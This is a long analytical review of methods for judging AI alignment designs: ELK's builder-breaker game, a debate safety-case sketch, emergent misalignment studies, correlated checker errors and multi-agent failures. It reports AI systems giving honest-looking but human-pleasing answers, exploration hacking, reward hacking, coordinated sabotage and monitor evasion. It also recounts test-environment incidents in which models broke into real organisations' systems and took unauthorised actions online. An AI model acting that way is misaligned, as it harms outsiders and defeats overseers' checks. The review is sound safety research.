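Separating the goal from the rationale helps because the goal can be wrong even if training achieves it. Suppose training produces a perfect predictor, as its makers intended, and someone asks it for a paper, written today, that completely solves the problem of making AI safe. Such a paper is so improbable that its most likely author might be a hostile superintelligence, in which case the model would predict what that superintelligence would write.

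The format also exposes gaps in a plan. *Evaluating OpenAI's alignment plans using training stories*, a post on LessWrong, applies it to a plan for an AI that does alignment research. In the optimistic version of the story, the model is safe because it has no goals of its own and can do nothing except this research. That specification describes what the model would do and what it would lack, but not how it would work. The rationale would have to explain why a model capable of original research would be unable to do anything else.

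### The diamond in the vault

A good way to challenge a training rationale is to describe a model that the training might produce but the developers would not want. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made this into a game at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a possible world where it fails.

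Their example is an AI that protects a diamond by operating a vault full of locks, sensors and other machinery. Part of the AI is a learned predictor. Given the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, it predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video people like. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look perfect. Yet the predictor could hardly have foreseen that video without somehow representing the picture, so the information people need is somewhere in its calculations. A round of the game goes like this:

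1. The builder adds a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, and trains it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" All the training examples are easy cases in which people can be sure of the answer. The builder hopes that the reporter will also be honest in hard cases.
2. The breaker supposes that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. It has a variable for what occupies each point in space. People use a different net, with variables such as "where the diamond is".
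3. The builder describes the reporter they want, a "direct translator". It looks through the predictor's points in space, finds the diamond, and gives its location in human terms.
4. The breaker describes a "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and reports that.
5. The builder looks for a reason why training would avoid the human simulator, and finds none.

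In every training example, a person watching the video reaches the truth. The two reporters therefore give identical answers and have identical loss, so training cannot favour either. They disagree only when the video misleads the person watching it. With the picture in front of the camera, the translator answers that the diamond has gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there. If the people who label the data make a mistake, the simulator will copy it and score better than the translator.

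The breaker wins only if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. These conditions exclude quibbles, such as whether a chair is still the same chair after someone has replaced it piece by piece.

Builders might next have a person operate the vault, tamper with the camera in ways that would fool other people, and then label the examples truthfully. This defeats a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer. But the breaker can imagine a reporter that simulates the best possible human detective, who would catch every trick a person could invent but miss one based on undiscovered physics. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach, in which researchers look for predictions that the model reached in an unusual way.

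### A critic for engineering proposals

The same procedure works on a less exotic system. The bridge-design service in Drexler's architecture needs a critic to find faults in proposals, and a developer might tell this training story about it:

- Specification: the critic works out how the structure would behave, and reports every serious fault that this analysis reveals, with the calculation.
- Desirability: engineers can check the calculations and reject dangerous designs. The critic gains nothing from a bridge being built or rejected.
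- Constraints: it must score well on 50,000 old designs. A panel of engineers rewards each fault they can confirm and deducts points for false alarms.
- Nudges: the critic starts from a model that already knows a great deal of engineering, so the easiest way to score well should be to report what it finds. Each review starts afresh, with no memory of earlier ones.

As a counterexample, suppose that training produces a critic that reports only the faults the panel would confirm. This critic behaves like an honest one wherever the panel is right. But suppose that 40 of the old designs have real faults that the panel doesn't recognise. An honest critic reports them and loses points because the panel counts them as false alarms. The other critic omits them and loses no points, so training slightly favours it over the honest critic.

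Engineers do miss such faults. London's Millennium Bridge opened in June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed from side to side. As it moved, people adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which made it sway more. The design codes of the time didn't cover this effect. A critic with a good model of how people walk might have predicted the sway and still left it out of the report, because a panel relying on the codes would have marked the prediction as a mistake.

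The developer could add bridges whose faults came to light in use, so that some of the labels come from what actually happened. That would help with swaying footbridges, but not with faults that have yet to cause trouble. For those, still nothing in the story pushes training towards the honest critic.

### A safety case with empty boxes

Another remedy is to give the panel an AI assistant. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer, a person judges, and training rewards the winner. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what developers would have to show before relying on debate. Safety cases for AI usually concern a system that exists, but a sketch makes the case for a hypothetical one, to find out which evidence is missing. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, grouped the arguments a safety case can use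 into four kinds: that the AI can't cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it.

The debate sketch describes a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back a paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre. They worry that the agent will sabotage research with false results. Buhl and colleagues need four claims to rule this out.

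| Claim | Evidence it would need | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the agent close to the best play in the debate game | A proof that efficient players can reach such play; evidence that the agent isn't avoiding high-scoring moves | Proof forthcoming; no known way to get the other evidence |
| An agent that plays this well is rarely wrong | A proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every possible argument; tests of human judges | Proof forthcoming; much work left on the judges |
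| The error rate stays low in use | Continued training on the agent's real work | Simple in principle |
| The remaining errors can't add up to a disaster | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage takes | Plausible only where single errors do little harm |

The worst gap is in the first row. An agent might avoid trying certain strong moves during training so that training never reinforces them, which is called exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues suspect this is the main way that stage could fail, but they call this suspicion mostly a hunch and leave its evidence box blank. They conclude that the whole argument "is not strong with current techniques".

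The fourth claim is more delicate than it looks. Suppose a run takes 1,000 actions, one action in 1,000 is bad on average, and sabotage needs five bad actions. If errors occur at random, about one run in 275 will contain five or more. But an agent that chose its moments could behave perfectly in four runs and make five errors in the next, with the same average. For *n* actions, an error rate of ε and *Z* bad actions needed, the average alone guarantees only that

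*P*(sabotage) ≤ *n*ε/*Z*

which here is one in five. Resetting the datacentre prevents one run from leaving messages for another, but something in the question itself might tell the agent which runs to spoil. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating.

### What happened to the proof

The forthcoming proofs had to deal with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find. Beth Barnes encountered them at OpenAI when people debated physics problems in front of a judge. The dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument because the honest one knew it contained a mistake but couldn't locate it.

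For example, a quick test can show that a number of several hundred digits isn't prime, even when nobody can find its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that such a number is prime, divide the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and say that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these ten claims is false but can't tell which.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's job so that it only estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The first debater then has to say which estimate is wrong and in which direction. If exactly one of the ten claims is false and neither side can tell which, the opponent gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. The dishonest debater can't improve much on those estimates, so it gains very little.

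The drawback is that honest arguments must be stable, meaning that small doubts about individual claims must not overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ. If each claim has a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. When two-thirds of the studies of a drug favour it, the claim that most studies favour it has a ρ of 4. For a chain of 50 claims that must all be true, ρ is 50.

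Their theorem gives the kind of margin that training stories lack. If the debaters play nearly as well as they can, the answers are right more than 1 − 5ε of the time, provided that two conditions each hold with a probability of at least

1 − ε/ρ^(*d*+1)

where *d* is the depth of the debate. The conditions are that the argument is stable and that the AI can correctly answer every question that arises in it. Take ρ as 4 and *d* as 3. To guarantee 95 percent accuracy, each condition may fail on at most one question in 25,600. At a depth of 6, the limit is about one in 1.6 million. Debate may work under looser conditions, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

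An early version of this theorem was wrong because it defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and later joined as co-authors. The current version dates from July 2026, more than a year after the sketch that relied on it. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote both, told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. He also said that when today's models debate, their accuracy drops sharply after a few turns, so experiments can't yet show how long debates between stronger systems would last.

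The sketch has been more useful for planning research than for showing that anything is safe. Pfau (2025) explains in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that the team at Britain's AI Security Institute uses such sketches to split a large safety claim into problems that people can work on in parallel. Irving lists follow-up posts from May and June 2025, including one on systematic human error and one on "unexploitable search", which is meant to stop an AI from using harmless-looking choices for harmful ends.

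*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) more broadly criticises work on AI alignment for tending to use safety cases to justify finished systems, whereas established safety engineering uses them to guide a system from design to retirement. The debate sketch does better on timing, since it was written before anyone could build the system. But it works through only one of the three dangers it identifies, false research papers, and leaves malicious code and escape from the datacentre for later.

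### The six tests again

The six design tests were made for machines, but they also show how these methods differ.

| Test | Training story | Builder and breaker | Debate sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure specified | The kind of model, often without a mechanism | The training strategy and a simplified model | The training game and the datacentre, but not the weights |
| Behaviour derived from validated models | No; nudges are mostly conjecture | No; a case only has to be possible | Partly; theorems about ideal players |
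| Margins larger than model error | None stated | Replaced by a demand to work in every case | An error limit with no measured value |
| Parts fit together | Checks the goal against the training | Examines one part closely | Links every claim to the evidence it needs |
| Function and conditions stated | Function, but seldom conditions | Yes | Yes, in detail |
| Refuting finding named | A different model that would score as well | A single counterexample | A list of findings that would defeat each claim |

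All three are weak on validated models but much stronger on identifying what would refute them, and analysis on paper is most useful for the second. The counterexample to the bridge critic required no computing power and revealed a fault in the scoring that a developer could start to fix the same day.

### When nobody finds a counterexample

A counterexample proves that a strategy can fail, but a search that finds none shows only that the people who looked didn't find one. How strongly this suggests that the strategy is sound depends on how good the searchers are and what fraction of strategies are sound to begin with. Suppose the searchers catch 80 percent of flawed strategies and never reject a sound one. If half of all strategies are sound, a strategy that passes has an 83 percent chance of being sound. If one in twenty is sound, the chance is only 21 percent.

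Even these figures may be too generous, because the builder designs each new strategy to answer the same breaker's last objection. After many rounds, the remaining flaws will tend to be the kind this breaker overlooks. In *My research methodology*, Christiano is careful to say that his guess of a 25 to 50 percent chance is for finding a strategy that "looks like it works", meaning that nobody can think of a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong.

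Critics can also object that the breaker's worlds are unrealistic, since no real network reasons with a tidy Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues agree that real models will be messier, but answer that a realistic model will probably do something similar among other things, and that the mess is unlikely to make honesty easier to train. They would find it strange if a method worked on complicated models but failed on a simple one. They also want strategies that keep working however capable models become, because a method that relies on AI being unable to outsmart people could fail with little warning soon after AI becomes able to.

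This is a good reply to a builder who claims that a strategy always works. It is weaker against one who claims only that the strategy usually works, because a possible failure might almost never happen, and the game provides no way to estimate how often it would happen. A breaker who insists on the worst case could reject a method that would have been safe in every training run ever carried out.

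Experience gives the breaker some support. Researchers saw obfuscated arguments in experiments with people before anyone had a theory of them. Irving also told 80,000 Hours that a Go program trained against a weak opponent of fixed strength picks up bad habits that beat that opponent but lose to a strong one. The bridge critic learns to satisfy its panel in much the same way.

The weight that contrived cases deserve may depend on what kind of problem alignment is. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* summarises an October 2025 talk in which Irving said that alignment might resemble either computer security or navigation. In computer security, an adversary seeks out the one case that the designers missed. If alignment is more like navigation, developers need to steer training into a region of good behaviour, and failures in remote cases hardly matter. Irving said that we don't know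 which is true, and that how people train and deploy AI may help decide it.

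## Evidence from experiments and deployed AI systems

Researchers can already test some of the assumptions behind these designs, though only on existing models, which are weaker than the systems the designs are meant for. These include the assumptions that a service trained for only one task will keep to it, that separate checkers will miss different faults, that the parts will work together as the diagram shows, and that any barrier in the diagram will also exist in the finished system.

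### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often make a service by fine-tuning a general model, which means training it further on examples of one task. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security holes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and called for eradicating humanity. This effect is now called emergent misalignment.

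Most of the effect disappeared when Betley's team presented nearly the same code as material for a security course, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The purpose that the examples implied therefore seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, report that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. This is a reason for caution when writing a training story, because claims about what training will favour often rest on the same kind of intuition.

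Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, replaced the insecure code with bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance. They fine-tuned nine models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, and all nine became misaligned to some extent with every dataset. They asked each model eight open-ended questions and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The 32-billion-weight Qwen model gave misaligned answers 18 to 39 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for a coding version of Qwen trained on insecure code. After training on the extreme sports advice, 90 percent of the misaligned answers were not about sport.

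A commenter on their post thought this result was weaker than it looked, because bad medical advice and bad relationship advice are both bad advice, whereas the generalization from code to life advice had proved hard to reproduce. The commenter added that Betley's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20 percent of the questions the team had selected, but to only 5.7 percent of its preregistered questions. A jailbroken version of the model, one that no longer refuses harmful requests, gave misaligned answers to 5.2 percent of the preregistered questions.

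Misalignment rates as low as 5 percent are hard to interpret. *Position* (2026), a paper on the need for stronger evidence in this field, describes fine-tuning a model on harmless data, such as unusual tastes in art and music. Of the model's 918 coherent responses, 54 (5.9 percent) were misaligned, about the same rate as for models trained on bad code in another study. Either harmless data can cause misalignment, or a score of that size partly reflects the questions and the judge used to measure it.

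Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether fine-tuning makes models misbehave on subjects outside the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They left out any item from the same subject area as the training data and compared each model with its version before fine-tuning. For 12 of the datasets, they trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls barely changed, which suggests that the effect is real. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could misbehave in quite different ways, so a designer who knows only the rate doesn't know what to guard against. However, the team trained each combination of model and dataset only once, and two runs of the same training can differ a great deal, as McCoy's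 100 versions of BERT did.

### Could anyone have predicted it?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a pattern that is visible before fine-tuning. They recorded the numbers **h** inside the original model as it read a question, and compared them with the average **c** for the training examples:

*d* = 1 − cos(**h**, **c**)

The distance *d* is 0 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions closer to the training data later drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation with distance of −0.73. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content cut the misalignment rate by 52.5 percent on average. This supports the commenter's point about short and long jumps. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*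 that they could use a model's internal numbers before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

This is the closest anyone has come to a validated model for this part of a design, but it falls short because the distance ranks questions by risk without giving the overall rate of misalignment. Li and colleagues also averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the network layer with the best correlation. Both choices make the pattern look clearer, although the pattern appears in many layers.

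Researchers disagree about the cause of emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the original model already contains something like a malicious character, learned from human writing, and fine-tuning strengthens it. In support, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a small set of internal directions throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, and that adding those directions to a model that had never had the bad training raised it to as much as 45.4 percent. Li and colleagues object that no single direction works for every dataset. They found a direction in a model trained on insecure code, and removing it from a model trained on bad medical advice made that second model worse. Both results could be right if different kinds of data cause misalignment in different ways.

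Soligo and colleagues offer a partial remedy, showing that a model can learn only the narrow behaviour if developers penalise changes to its other answers during training. Without the penalty, training tends towards the general solution, which reaches a lower loss and is more stable. Developers can therefore make a part narrower than ordinary fine-tuning would, but only if they know the penalty is needed.

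Most of these experiments used deliberately bad training data, whereas a company training a bridge critic would try to use good data. But Domingues and colleagues note that the effect has also followed reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring, and a critic that learns to produce whatever its panel of engineers rates highly is doing something similar. All the experiments also started from general models. A small network trained only on bridge data would have no views about humanity to corrupt, though it would probably be a worse critic.

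### Checkers that make the same mistakes

In the calculation for the bridge service, the value of three checkers depended on the share of their misses that had a common cause. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured a related quantity in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one public leaderboard (71 models, 14,042 multiple-choice questions) and 42 percent of the time on another (349 models, 12,032 questions). Random wrong answers would have matched 33 percent and 12.7 percent of the time, respectively.

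Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, as expected, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Buying checkers from two suppliers is therefore not a reliable way to ensure that they differ.

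The 60 percent figure from Kim and colleagues measures how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. It cannot be used in the three-checker calculation, which requires the rate at which checkers fail together. If a checker can only pass or reject a design, two checkers that both miss a fault always give the same wrong answer, so their agreement by this measure would be 100 percent even if their errors were completely independent.

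Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured a more suitable quantity. They asked pairs of models to judge whether fixed claims were true, using 15 open models with between 1.7 and 405 billion weights. If two checkers wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

*P*(both accept) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

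The average correlation was about 0.25. Two independent checkers that each miss 5 percent of faults would both miss the same fault 0.25 percent of the time. A correlation of 0.25 adds about 1.19 percentage points, raising the rate to about 1.44 percent, nearly six times as high.

| Quantity | Value for two independent pass-or-reject checkers | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 100% | 42% and 60%, on multiple-choice questions |
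| Correlation between errors | 0 | About 0.25, on true-or-false claims |
| Share of misses with a common cause | 0 | None; a correlation of 0.25 would imply about 26% at a 5% miss rate |

The 26 percent in the last row assumes that common causes produce all of the correlation. On that assumption, three checkers would all miss about 1 dangerous fault in 77, which is less than four times better than one checker and still far above the town's limit of 1 in 1,000. But the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often all three miss the same fault. The same pairwise figures are compatible with any rate from zero to about 1 in 70. Finding the actual rate would require testing the three together.

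Errors can also be correlated without a common cause in the ordinary sense. Two engineers with separate educations will both do worse on hard problems than on easy ones, which is enough to correlate their mistakes. The reason for the correlation doesn't change how many bad bridges the town gets, but it does affect the remedy, because replacing a faulty textbook won't make a hard problem easier.

Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their misses from 0.36 to 0.26 when one method was used to judge truth from the models' internal numbers. The rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with a second method it rose slightly. They conclude that choosing models from different families helps little. It may help more when the checkers are more accurate. At a miss rate of 5 percent, correlation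 accounts for more than four-fifths of the joint misses, and the same reduction in correlation would remove about a quarter of them. Adding more judges also helps less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two independent votes.

They also devised a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give each model a pair of claims of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, because both have accepted the false one. A designer could run this check on a working system. It misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, and such errors make up a larger share of a model's errors the more consistent it is.

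None of these tests involved engineering designs, and no one searched for claims that would fool both models, as a powerful generator in the bridge service might in effect do. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's work than when both judge fixed claims.

### When the parts don't combine

A system can be unreliable even when its parts are reliable. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) examined seven open-source systems in which several language-model agents share a job. One of them, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with separate agents for design, coding and testing. Six of the systems, running on GPT-4o and Claude 3 models, succeeded on between 13 and 59 percent of their tasks, though the tasks differed too much to compare the systems fairly.

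Six experts read the records of more than 200 tasks. The records averaged over 15,000 lines each. In the April 2025 version of the paper, they sort the failures into 14 kinds under three headings.

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.8% | An agent disobeys its role, repeats a step or doesn't know when to stop |
| Coordination between agents | 36.9% | An agent withholds information or ignores what another agent told it |
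| Verification | 21.3% | The system stops too early, or checks its work badly or not at all |

These are shares of the failures that occurred, so they don't give the chance that a new system will fail. Three experts who labelled the same records barely agreed at first. After they revised the definitions over several rounds, their agreement reached 0.88 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

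Cemri and colleagues conclude that many of the failures come from the way people organise the agents, and conjecture that better models alone will not fix them. Their categories slightly favour this conclusion. For example, an agent that disobeys a clear instruction counts as a specification failure, though a better model might have obeyed. Changing the design of the systems helped, with a gain of 15.6 percent for ChatDev, but many failures remained. The study doesn't show how today's much stronger models would behave in the same arrangements.

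More recent work suggests that at least some of these problems come from the conversation itself. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 failed runs in which agents exchanged answers over several rounds, on subjects from medicine to finance. Failures to correct an error and bad joint decisions were more common than isolated mistakes in the first round. Many failures appeared only after the agents had seen one another's answers. In some runs, the other agents persuaded an agent with the right answer to change it.

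This gives Drexler's rules against collusion a second justification, because when critics can't confer and each can block a plan, none can talk another out of a correct objection. But limiting communication causes other failures, which *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) catalogues for agents that keep their information private. These agents have no shared conversation history to lose, but a team may never discover that one of its members has the ability it needs, or may find that member only if it words the request in a certain way. A designer who hides information from the parts of a service therefore needs to compare the failures this prevents with the ones it causes.

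An exploratory engineer would want to predict such failures from the design. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a small step in this direction. A group whose members criticised one another abandoned a minority view, while a chain of agents ended with a confident estimate because no later stage had checked the thin evidence from the earlier ones. On this evidence, predicting the most likely failures from the specification alone "appears feasible". This is encouraging, but a few case studies are far from a validated model, and it is easier to predict the kind of failure than its frequency.

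### The missing wall

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which a barrier specified in the design was missing from the system as built. During security exercises, Anthropic's Claude models had to retrieve a piece of secret information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The models were told that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected to the internet. In seven runs, they broke into the systems of real organisations.

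The safety argument depended on isolation, since a model that can't reach the outside world can't damage it. Isolation also seemed to make it acceptable to run the exercises without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts in its released products. The layers of protection were therefore not independent, and when isolation failed, only the model's own behaviour was left to protect the public.

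That layer failed too. In its first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic treated the events as closer to operational mistakes, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it thought this had been too generous, because the models had discounted good evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly. In the case that worried Anthropic most, researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, with clearer evidence that the target was real. It kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped during the original incident as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns.

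Anthropic also tested its monitors on the records. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A checker that relies on the checked system's account of the situation can repeat that system's mistake, even if the two are otherwise very different.

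Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been closed off as intended. That is very likely true of these four cases, and it supports using limits that software enforces, as long as somebody checks that the limits exist. A designer could have checked by trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment before every exercise.

Isolation would not have addressed other incidents from the same summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) mentions one in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The designs therefore need separate claims that the isolation is in place, that it is strong enough, and that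 whatever passes through its permitted channels is harmless.

The incidents are hard to turn into a failure rate. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, and found six of the seven runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Most of those exercises may have given the model no reason to attack anything outside, so the rate in exercises like the ones in the incidents could be far higher. In a simulated copy of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent. Before doing so, those newer models always wrote that they were in a simulation, which was true this time. Anthropic is rightly cautious about what they would do in the real world and about what its pre-release tests can reveal, since those tests had given no warning of problems this severe.

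### Organised services or trained agents

Today's products only partly match the AI services Drexler described in 2019, since one general model now fills most of the roles. He has accepted that language models may make general agents easier to build than he thought.

He still sees the new "agentic" products as organised services. On AI Prospects, he argues that a model has no built-in drive to preserve itself, because developers select models for how well they perform tasks, whereas evolution selected animals for survival. A model can represent a goal, and pursue it when a task requires, without having a goal of its own that organises everything it does. A product that splits a programming job among several copies of a model, each with its own instructions and budget, fits this description well.

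On the opposing reading, the organisation of the work has moved from the surrounding software into the model's weights. Companies now train general models by trial and error to work through long tasks and choose their own steps. Anthropic's incidents illustrate this. In each run, a single copy of a model worked on one exercise for roughly 10 to 34 hours and was plainly acting as an agent, although nobody had divided the work into a planner, a critic and an operator.

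The incidents also lend Drexler some support, since Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between copies and no attempt to hide what the models had done. But the incidents count against the idea that a bounded task has bounded effects. Retrieving one piece of information is about as bounded as a task can be, and the models harmed outsiders to finish it.

The two readings differ on two points that experiments could test. The first is whether dividing a system into services makes it more capable. A developer could give the same job and computing budget to a structured team and to a single copy of the model. If the single copy did as well, the structure would not be the source of the ability. Cemri and colleagues note that in 2025 teams of agents often performed little better than single agents. Equal performance would weaken Drexler's expectation that developers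 will adopt the structure for its performance. It wouldn't refute his advice, because a structure that makes a system safer is worth having even if it adds no capability.

The other point is whether a system has aims that outlast its task. An action that takes effort now and helps only in a later job would be evidence that it does. Suppose a system can ask for extra permissions that its present task doesn't need. Researchers could run it many times with no later job, and many times with a later job in which the permissions would be useful but which nobody has asked it to prepare for. If Drexler is right, the rate of requests should be the same in both groups. If the rate were 1 percent without a later job and 2 percent with one, about 2,300 runs in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

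A model that recognised the test might behave differently in it, so records of ordinary use would be better evidence. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts after the incidents, which shows that a search on that scale is practical. However, it was looking for signs of internet access, so the scan would not have detected a model that quietly collected permissions for later use.
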